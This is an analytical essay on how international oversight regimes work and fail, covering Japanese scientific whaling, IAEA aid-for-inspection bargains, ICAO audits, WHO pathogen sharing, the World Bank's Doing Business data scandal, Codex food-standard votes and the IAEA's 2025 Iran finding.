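Governments now know what atmospheric research can reveal. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, in July 2026 Saudi Arabia and India insisted that new stations be voluntary and not be used for policing, and Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would have to agree to it. Requiring such agreement would have given China a say over the stations in South Korea and Japan.

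### Scientific whaling

Members of the 1946 whaling convention set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1982 they voted for a moratorium, which reduced all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season while scientists reassessed whale stocks.

Article VIII of the convention lets any member government issue permits to its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the government decides how many whales they may kill. Killing whales under these permits is exempt from the rest of the convention. The IWC's Scientific Committee can comment on a proposed permit but cannot block it. The article also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is legal.

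Japan first objected to the moratorium, then withdrew its objection under American pressure. In 1987, as its commercial hunt in the Antarctic came to an end, it began a research programme there called JARPA. Two more programmes followed:

| Programme | Seasons | Planned catch of minke whales per year | Minke whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300, later 400 | About 6,700 |
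| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 850 | About 3,600 by 2013 |
| NEWREP-A | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 | 1,332 |

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. It pointed out that Japan had killed only 840 whales worldwide for research in the 31 years before the moratorium.

Japan's defence was stronger than its critics often admit. The moratorium was supposed to last while scientists reassessed the stocks, and Japan said it was collecting the data they would need to set safe catch limits. Some of the data, such as a whale's age, which is read from its earplugs, were hard to get from a living animal. A 2006 review for the IWC also found that JARPA's results could improve the management of minke whales, although the commission's method for setting catch limits did not require those results. The Antarctic had hundreds of thousands of minke whales, so the hunt was unlikely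 to endanger the species.

The court ruled against Japan on 31 March 2014, by 12 votes to 4. It accepted that JARPA II involved scientific research, that killing whales for research could be lawful, and that selling the meat did not by itself make a permit illegal. But it held that a government cannot settle whether a hunt is "for purposes of" research just by saying so. The court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, and found several problems:

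- Japan had not seriously examined whether methods that leave whales alive could replace some of the killing.
- It had more than doubled the planned catch of minke whales without a convincing scientific reason.
- It planned to take 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year but had killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons. It caught only 103 minke whales in one season, yet left its aims and targets unchanged.
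- After about 3,600 minke whales, it could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. These used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives.

The third point particularly weakened Japan's case. Protesters had disrupted some hunts, which partly explains the low catches, but Japan maintained that 103 whales were enough for useful results. That made it hard to see why the programme needed 850. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. The Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, dissented, arguing that the court should have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith.

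Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life, and two months later its fleet left for the Antarctic under a new plan, NEWREP-A. The plan cut the annual catch to 333 and included more non-lethal work, but an IWC expert panel had found that Japan had not demonstrated the need to kill whales. In 2018 the IWC rejected Japan's proposal to bring back commercial whaling. Japan left the organization in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where it now sets its own catch limits.

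### What separates the two cases

The research itself, rather than any scientific finding, weakened the whaling limit, because every whale that Japan killed under a research permit was one that the limit would otherwise have protected. Measuring CFC-11 in the air doesn't undermine limits on its production in this way, because it doesn't require anyone to produce more.

The two cases also differed in who controlled the research. The factories that made CFC-11 had no influence over the stations that detected it, and two networks could check each other's results. In the whaling case, the Japanese government chose the questions, the methods and how many whales to kill. The institute that did the research sold the meat to help pay for its work, so a smaller sample would have reduced its income.

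The two atmospheric networks publish their measurements, so other scientists can repeat the calculations or look for another explanation. Japan reported its results to the IWC, and outside researchers could apply for access to data. But they could not repeat the sampling without a permit to kill whales, and they had no say in what Japan collected.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, and the industries also differed. Most users of CFCs had found substitutes, but whalers cannot substitute another animal for whales.

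An exemption for research does not have to undermine a rule. The Montreal Protocol also has one, which allows laboratories to use small amounts of banned substances. But the parties grant it jointly, require high purity and small containers, and collect annual reports on its use. They can also narrow it, a power the IWC did not have over Japan's permits. In 1999 the parties decided to withdraw the exemption for three uses, including tests for oil in water, because laboratories had other ways to do them.

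## Offering assistance and benefits in return for oversight

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both were building refrigerator industries that relied on CFCs, and neither wanted to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and both then had to limit their CFCs and report CFC figures every year.

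Many regimes rest on a bargain in which a state accepts rules, inspections or a duty to share data in return for money, technology, training or medicine. Combining the two, known as issue linkage, can attract states that would refuse inspections alone, but it doesn't guarantee that they will comply after joining.

### What makes the bargain hold

Suppose the ten governments in the solvent treaty invite an eleventh country to join and offer its factories subsidized filters. The filters are worth B to the new member each year, and inspections cost it C in trouble and lost secrecy. It gains by joining if B is greater than C. Once it has joined, it could also cheat and gain T. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch it, and q the chance that the other governments then stop the filters. The country does better by keeping its word if

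p × q × B > T

If B is 10 and C is 3, the country joins. If T is 2, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, it expects to lose 4 by cheating and gain 2, so it complies. But if q is only 0.2, because the other governments can seldom agree to stop supplying the filters, the expected loss falls to 1 and the country cheats. It still has the same reason to belong to the treaty, so a long list of members is poor evidence that they comply.

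B should include only future benefits. If the ten governments delivered a lifetime's supply of filters on the first day, they would have nothing left to withhold.

Aid can also make cheating more attractive. Suppose engineers trained to install the filters could also run a secret factory, raising the temptation, T, from 2 to 5. The expected loss of 4 would then be too small to deter cheating. Doubling the aid would raise the loss to 8, but if it also doubled the temptation to 10, the country would still cheat. For the bargain to work, members must value the benefit, risk losing it if they cheat, and be unable to use it to break the rules.

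### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace, and the IAEA's founding Statute adopted the idea. Article II gives the agency a dual mandate to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose.

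The agency was originally designed to make inspections a condition of aid. It would supply reactors and fuel and check how countries used them, and would check other projects if the governments involved asked. Under Article XII, if a state breaks the terms and does not correct the problem, the agency's board can suspend assistance and ask for equipment back.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the bargain much broader. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material unrelated to aid. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises cooperation in developing it. The IAEA contributes through its technical cooperation programme, which trains cancer specialists, helps farmers control insect pests, studies groundwater and advises on nuclear power. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*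 (Ford 2018), a senior US official presented this work as a benefit that developing countries get from the nonproliferation regime.

The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* reports that some governments in the Global South have kept their distance from the IAEA because they cannot see how it would help them. A health ministry that is short of nurses, for example, may have little use for an isotope laboratory. Funding for assistance is also less secure than funding for inspections. Members must pay their share of the agency's regular budget, which covers most safeguards work, but contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked governments to make this funding predictable, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

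The aid is only loosely conditional. A country qualifies by belonging to the IAEA, whether or not it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty and has built nuclear weapons, still takes part in the programme. Statistical evidence suggests that politics also affects who gets aid. Countries that disagree with the United States on policy become more likely to receive it when they sit on the agency's board, or after they make important nuclear concessions.

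The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has sometimes cut aid. In June 1994 it suspended most assistance to North Korea, which was obstructing inspectors, and North Korea left the agency within days. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the board stopped 22 of the agency's 55 projects there, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Both governments valued the aid far less than their nuclear programmes. Threatening to withdraw technical assistance is more likely to influence a state with only a mild interest in weapons.

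### Whether nuclear aid spreads weapons

The more serious worry is that the aid itself helps states build bombs. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a doctoral dissertation by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2008), tested this using more than 2,000 agreements in which one country promised another nuclear technology, material or knowledge for peaceful use. Fuhrmann counted how many agreements each country had accumulated by each year from 1950 to 2000. He used one statistical model to estimate how this number affected the chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one in a given year, and another to estimate its effect on the chance of acquiring a weapon. Both models took account of wealth, industry, military threats and political system.

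Sources disagree about when some weapons programmes began, so Fuhrmann used two lists of dates. The table gives the results from both.

| Change in a country's situation | Effect on the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Effect on the yearly chance of acquiring a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One more cooperation agreement | +11 to +12% | +8 to +12% |
| One more military dispute a year | +31 to +51% | +54 to +76% |
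| Enough heavy industry to pass a set threshold | +236 to +325% | +7,500 to +16,200% |
| A long-running rivalry with another state | +751 to +868% | +900 to +1,200% |

Increases of 11 percent per agreement add up. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it started its programme. The dissertation says that the eight additional agreements raised the yearly chance of starting one by 88 percent, which is eight times 11, but increases compound in this kind of model, so the figure should be about 130 percent. The chance is still low. One of the lists has only 13 countries starting programmes after 1950, in a sample of almost 7,000 country-years, or about 0.19 percent a year. One more agreement would raise that to about 0.21 percent.

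With so few cases, the estimates are fragile. When agreements are the only factor in the model, each one raises the chance of starting a programme by less than 2 percent, so the larger figure depends on including the other factors. The increase of 16,200 percent in the chance of acquiring a weapon also suggests that the results depend heavily on a handful of countries. The number of agreements is a crude measure of aid, since Luxembourg had 63 and India had 39.

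A more basic objection is that states may seek civilian aid because they already want weapons. Fuhrmann tried to separate this effect from the effect of the aid itself by predicting each country's agreements from other facts, such as the price of oil and whether a neighbour was importing nuclear technology, and using the prediction in place of the actual number. The link with weapons remained. But the method is valid only if those facts have no effect on the pursuit of weapons except through the agreements or other factors in the model. One of the facts was whether the country was a rival of a superpower, which is a good reason to want a bomb even without aid, so the test weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

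The published version of the study, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), found a stronger effect in countries that faced security threats. It also concluded that apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increases the risk. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann cites India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Canada ended its cooperation after the test, but India kept the plutonium and the expertise.

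These agreements were between governments, many of which asked for little in return on nonproliferation. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that suppliers mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, with very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided them. The results may therefore apply more to aid given for strategic reasons than to the IAEA's bargain.

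Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out although it is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (producing nuclear fuel and dealing with it after use) were more likely to pursue weapons. This is worrying because the IAEA's aid comes with a promise of peaceful use. But here too, states may have sought aid because they wanted weapons, and the finding does not extend to aid for cancer clinics or pest control.

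The main evidence on the other side comes from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Miller found that countries running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek weapons, those with reactors running or under construction were not significantly more likely to get them. Miller accepts that an energy programme provides useful skills and material, but argues that it also brings more scrutiny from inspectors, foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme more likely to be noticed. A country that depends on foreign fuel also has more to lose from sanctions.

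Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation often makes it harder for developing countries to build weapons. That could happen if, for example, the scientists it trains take jobs abroad.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. A training course or a research reactor gives a country most of the benefit at the start. A power station needs fuel, parts and repairs for decades, so its suppliers can keep threatening to withhold them. The threat works only while the supplier has customers, and a Belfer Center policy brief (2017) warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry was reducing this kind of US influence. An agency that wanted leverage from nuclear aid would do better to offer fuel and maintenance than help with making fuel, though some governments want their own fuel industry so that nobody can cut them off.

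### Aviation audits and access to foreign airports

Assistance is less dangerous in aviation, because a government cannot easily use a course for safety inspectors to develop weapons. Countries also value the main benefit, permission for their airlines to fly abroad.

ICAO's first mandatory audits, in 1999, covered pilot licences, the operation of aircraft and their airworthiness, and from 2005 ICAO extended them to nearly all its safety standards. Auditors examine the government's system for overseeing aviation, not individual aircraft. They ask whether it has suitable laws, enough trained inspectors, a working procedure for licensing airlines and a way to make airlines fix problems. ICAO then calculates a score for effective implementation:

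score = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply to the country

If 700 questions apply and the auditors are satisfied with the answers to 490, the score is 70 percent. The worldwide average was also about 70 percent in the mid-2020s, up from about 60 percent in the early 2010s. Scores vary widely, and many African countries score much lower than the average.

The audits also show what help a country needs. A government that fails an audit must plan how to correct the faults, and ICAO can send advisers, train inspectors or help several small countries share a team. The results can also show ICAO that a standard is unclear or that many countries cannot meet it. However, governments often have to pay for ICAO's larger assistance projects, so those that most need help may be unable to afford it.

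ICAO's member countries can close their airports to an airline, which ICAO itself cannot do. The United States puts countries that fail its own assessment in Category 2, and their airlines then cannot start new services to the United States. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines banned from its airspace, which sometimes includes every airline that a country licenses.

Thailand came under pressure to improve its aviation oversight in 2015, when ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how it licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating to Category 2. Thailand created a new regulator, brought in foreign advisers and checked its international airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Airlines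 lost business while the restrictions lasted, which gave the government a much stronger reason to act than a low audit score alone.

It is harder to show that audits make flying safer. Indonesia's audit score rose from about 45 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2017, and in 2018 the EU lifted the last of the bans it had imposed on Indonesian airlines in 2007. Four months later a Lion Air jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's response, but also a serious design flaw in the plane, a Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators in the United States, which had one of the higher audit scores, had approved the plane.

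Serious accidents are so rare that we can learn little from them about a single country's safety. One crash therefore doesn't prove that the improvement in Indonesia was only on paper. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights. They would average one fatal accident every ten years, and the chance of a decade without one would be 37 percent. If reforms halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61 percent, so a decade without a fatal accident is quite likely either way.

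Countries with low scores in ICAO's audits have tended to have more accidents per flight, but they are also often poorer, with older aircraft and worse airports, which may explain the difference. A better test would compare the change in accidents after an audit in countries that ICAO happened to visit early with the change over the same period in similar countries that it visited later. Without such a test, the scores for separate parts of the oversight system offer some evidence. Countries have generally done better on passing laws than on hiring qualified inspectors, monitoring airlines and resolving the problems they find. This suggests that much of the early progress in many countries is in legislation rather than in practice, though inspectors need a law before they can ground an airline.

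### How Indonesia stopped sending virus samples

In the nuclear and aviation bargains, other governments or an agency can withhold a benefit from a state that resists oversight. With infectious diseases, a state can withhold the samples that scientists need until it gets the benefit it wants.

Since 1952 a WHO network of laboratories has tracked influenza. National laboratories send virus samples to a few specialized centres, which look for dangerous changes and choose strains for vaccines. WHO passed these strains to manufacturers, who sold the vaccines mostly to rich countries. Poorer countries supplied samples with no assurance that they could buy the vaccine in a pandemic.

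By the end of 2006 more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. After the government learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to the WHO network. Indonesian laboratories kept testing patients, so monitoring within the country continued. But scientists elsewhere could no longer check properly whether the virus was becoming resistant to drugs, adapting to humans or changing so much that planned vaccines would not work. In 2008 the minister said that Indonesia would also stop announcing deaths as they happened.

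The refusal put Indonesians and other countries at risk, but it got governments to negotiate. Indonesia sent some samples in 2007, and in 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Laboratories in the network agree to share flu viruses with pandemic potential. A vaccine manufacturer that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of the pandemic vaccine it makes, or to reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices. Together, manufacturers also pay about $28 million a year, half the estimated cost of running the network.

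Because companies sign before a pandemic begins, WHO doesn't have to bargain with them while governments are competing for doses. Nobody yet knows whether the contracts would hold, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The framework doesn't cover seasonal flu or any other disease, so when Covid-19 arrived, countries that shared samples and genetic sequences had no comparable claim on vaccines. Some suffered for being open. After South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa in response.

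### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. They cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. A dispute over benefits is therefore delaying the treaty's provisions on preventing and detecting outbreaks as well.

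The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the Africa Group and the European Union put forward competing models. Both would use binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and recognized databases for genetic sequences. They differ on where to keep samples and data, what terms to share them on, and when a user should owe something in return.

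Developing countries have concentrated on the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts, according to Buder. Some governments want the full text in the annex, so that every company faces the same terms. Others want the annex to set minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. Nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round raised the issue, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Their insistence is understandable, because a country hands over a virus within days of an outbreak, but the vaccine becomes available months later, when the country has nothing left to withhold.

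The September round ended without consensus, even on which pathogens the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, says that delegates nevertheless saw their positions converging and felt no need to rush. But one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The November round did not complete the text either. Governments now aim to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

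James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, thinks the central idea is mistaken. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that samples and sequences give poor countries little reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. If a virus reaches six countries and each has a 20 percent chance of releasing its sequence without conditions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. In 2020, companies began designing Covid-19 vaccines before they had a sample, using a sequence that scientists had posted online. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, has also sought direct agreements with African governments that link health aid to sharing samples.

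Love adds that restricting access to information slows the research that a pandemic requires, and that tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. The proposed alternative is for governments to impose the duty to share when a company applies for approval to sell a vaccine. Every manufacturer needs that approval, wherever it got the virus, and scientists could exchange data freely. But the governments with the largest markets would have the most leverage, and they would have to use it to secure doses for other countries. During Covid-19, many of them used their buying power to get vaccines for their own citizens first.

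## How one function can distort another

Indonesia's dispute with WHO over vaccines also harmed flu monitoring. Trouble in one function can spread to another in two ways. Managers may distort a function to serve another of the organization's interests, such as raising money. Or outsiders may fight over a function because its results now have consequences elsewhere, for example in a trade dispute or at the UN Security Council. Stricter rules for staff may stop managers from altering results, but they won't stop governments from disputing results that were honestly produced.

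### Rewarded work and neglected work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) shows how rewarding good work can leave an employer worse off. In their model, a worker does several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. If the employer pays for the tasks that are easy to measure, the worker spends more time on them and less on the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching anything the test leaves out.

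An office in the solvent treaty's secretariat might face the same choice. It has 100 staff days a month to divide between answering requests from member governments and rechecking sensor readings. Governments notice quick answers and reward the office with a bigger budget, but nobody outside it can tell how carefully the staff check the readings. If the staff spend *a* days on requests and *b* days on checks, their work is worth this much to the governments:

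value = 4√a + 3√b

The square roots mean that each extra day on a task adds less than the day before.

| How the staff divide their time | Days on requests | Days on checks | Value of requests | Value of checks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 64 | 36 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Even division | 50 | 50 | 28.3 | 21.2 | 49.5 |
| Rewarded task only | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An office head who cares only about the budget will spend all 100 days on requests. The governments then get a fifth less total value than they would from the best division of those days. But the part they can see rises by a quarter, from 32 to 40, so they may well conclude that the office is improving.

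If the governments rewarded neither task and the staff split their time evenly, the total would be 49.5, almost the best possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the work well. Their explanation depends on the assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If the staff did much less, a fixed wage would look much worse.

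The model also gives a formula for how strongly to reward a measurable task when the other task can't be measured at all:

reward = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + R)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. k is the amount of effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the agent adds to the measured one. R grows with the agent's dislike of risk and with the errors in the measurement. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and R is zero, the best reward is 4 when the tasks don't compete (k = 0). It falls to 1 when k is 0.5. When k is 0.8, the formula gives a negative number, so the principal should set the reward at zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the reward should be larger.

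International organizations fit this model only roughly, because their staff seldom earn bonuses and the principal is a group of governments that want different things. Budgets and reappointments can still work as rewards. The model also describes neglect rather than falsification, since the staff in the example stop looking for errors but never change a reading. One remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people, which is also an argument for dividing functions between separate bodies.

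### China's place in the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank lends money to governments and depends on its member governments for capital. From 2003 to 2019 it also ranked those same governments in *Doing Business*, a yearly report that scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company.

In 2017 the World Bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. China had ranked 78th in the previous year's Doing Business report. Drafts of the 2018 edition ranked it 85th, but the published edition ranked it 78th again. Nothing looked odd to readers because China's rank appeared unchanged.

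In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data. The Bank paused the report and began a series of reviews, and its correction put China back at 85th. In January 2021 it also hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm reviewed some 80,000 documents, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents the findings.

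The investigators concluded that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed for a change in method that would raise China's score. Staff tried several ideas without success, including adding data from Hong Kong. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, by the economist Niepelt, quotes a press account saying that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, "became directly involved". Staff then changed the figures for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. The changes raised China's overall score by less than one point out of 100, enough to move it up seven places.

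Georgieva later thanked a senior research director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". He took this to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations, according to the finance magazine CFO's report on the investigation.

Georgieva, who headed the IMF by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with them as they related to her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the post. Kim did not respond to a request for comment from Fox Business. It is well established that staff changed the data, but who wanted the changes, and why, is still disputed. No one has shown that China made its support depend on the ranking. Members approved a capital increase of $13 billion in April 2018, and they might have done so even if China had ranked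 85th.

The capital negotiations also can't explain every irregularity. The investigation covered changes to the figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition, two years later. When the Bank corrected them, Saudi Arabia dropped one place, from 62nd to 63rd, while Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th. Somebody had made Azerbaijan look worse than it was, which a general wish to please governments does not easily explain.

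The multitask model explains part of this case. Everyone could see whether the Bank raised its capital, but almost nobody could see whether it had scored China's tax system correctly. However, the problem went beyond neglect. Checking a reading and answering a letter compete only for time, which extra staff can provide. Extra staff would not have helped the Bank in the same way because, by the investigators' account, an accurate ranking would itself have made the fundraising harder.

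Pressure from Chinese officials, who had complained about their country's position, also mattered. They cared about the ranking because investors and politicians paid attention to it, and that attention gave the Bank more reason to alter the index.

A separate publisher might have resisted pressure better, but its ranking would have been just as fragile. Paul Romer, the Bank's former chief economist, had warned publicly that the results were easy to manipulate. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says the affair proved him right. He was responsible for the 2017 edition and is hardly a neutral witness, but the size of China's move supports his point. Academics who reviewed the method for the Bank pointed out a further conflict of interest. The Bank was selling governments advice on improving their scores while it was scoring them, and the reviewers told it to stop selling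 that advice.

The World Bank published the findings in its *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* on 16 September 2021 and ended the index the same day. Its replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores economies on ten topics and adds surveys of companies, but it has no overall ranking. Dropping the ranking removes the single number that governments fought over, and probably some of the public attention that had pushed them to reform, but the Bank still lends to the governments it scores.

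### How trade law changed the votes on food

A World Trade Organization treaty caused trouble for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards. Until 1995, governments could ignore Codex standards they disliked, and most standards passed by consensus. The World Trade Organization opened in January of that year with an agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health that names Codex as the source of international food safety standards.

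Codex standards are still voluntary, but they now affect who wins trade disputes. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, trade judges presume that the rule is lawful. A country may keep a stricter rule, but if another member complains, it must justify the rule with a scientific risk assessment. Losing can be expensive because the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's exports. When delegates vote on a Codex standard, they therefore also affect their countries' chances in future trade disputes.

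The change soon showed in a long-running dispute over beef. Farmers in the United States gave cattle growth hormones, and the European Union banned both the practice and meat from treated cattle. In 1991 Codex members voted down proposed standards for the hormones. In July 1995, six months after the trade agreement took effect, they voted again and adopted standards for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

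The United States and Canada then brought a case against the European ban. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway, and the next year arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs worth $116.8 million a year. But the appeal judges also ruled that governments do not have to conform to Codex standards. A country can set a stricter rule if it has the science to support it, which limits the legal weight of a Codex vote.

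Trade law only partly explains the hormone dispute, which began in the 1980s. Members had already broken with consensus in 1991, when the trade agreement was still a draft. Once the agreement took effect in 1995, losing had more serious consequences.

Codex relies on the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives for its science. The UN's food agency (FAO) and WHO appoint the committee's members as independent experts, not as government representatives. For a veterinary drug, the members first look for the highest daily dose that has no effect in studies of animals or people. They divide that dose by a safety factor to get an acceptable daily intake, then propose limits on residues in meat that should keep consumers below that intake. Governments decide whether to adopt the limits.

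The next close vote concerned ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs and cattle lean. The committee had set the acceptable intake at 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. The proposed limits, as UN News (2012) listed them, were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would take in

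(0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) = 11.5 micrograms

That is about a fifth of the acceptable amount. This simplified calculation leaves out the substances the drug breaks down into, but it shows how the committee connects a safe dose to a rule an inspector can check.

Opponents had scientific objections as well as political ones. In 2009 the EU's food safety agency pointed out that the acceptable intake rested on a study of only six men. China argued that its people eat more organs such as lungs. The committee examined Chinese data and kept its proposals. The US government, which had an obvious commercial interest, accused the EU of blocking standards that independent scientists had found safe, in the American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012). The EU forbids growth promoters however little residue they leave, so no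 safety assessment was likely to change its vote.

Governments on both sides understood that the decision could affect trade disputes. Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012) said it would probably help exporters challenge strict limits or bans at the WTO. On 5 July 2012, Codex members adopted the ractopamine limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the adoption of a world standard by a simple majority. The EU kept its ban on ractopamine.

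Votes of this kind were rare in Codex. An American feed industry group called the ractopamine vote only the third in Codex's 49 years, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). The true number is a little higher, since members had already voted on hormones in 1991 and 1995 and on mineral water in 1997. The USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members adopted more than 20 new standards at the same session. Legal weight made a few commercially important standards much harder to settle, but it did not make every standard contentious.

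The fight also did not change the residue limits that the expert committee had recommended, which members adopted after a delay of several years. If trade interests distorted anything, they distorted the timing and acceptance of the standard more than its content. An exporter might say that the fight ended as it should, because members adopted the scientists' limits. An importer could reply that 67 governments opposed the standard, and that one with so little support can do little to settle disputes between them.

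Legal weight arguably also improved Codex. Governments can easily agree on a standard they are free to ignore, so the consensus of the earlier years may partly reflect how little was at stake. Once standards affected trade, governments had a reason to attend meetings, send experts and read the evidence. In 1995, 62 countries voted for or against the hormone standards, and in 2012, 136 voted on ractopamine. Codex had gained members in the meantime, but not nearly enough to explain the increase. Many governments also use the standards as a basis for national law, which is their intended purpose.

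### Iran and the inspectors

A judgment by the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can have much more serious consequences than a tariff, because it can lead to Security Council sanctions. A state that expects a judgment against it therefore has a reason to distrust the inspectors, who need its cooperation. A war complicated this problem in 2025 and 2026.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Most of the activities dated from before the early 2000s. In the resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement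 with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board stated that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for the US-Iran talks then under way.

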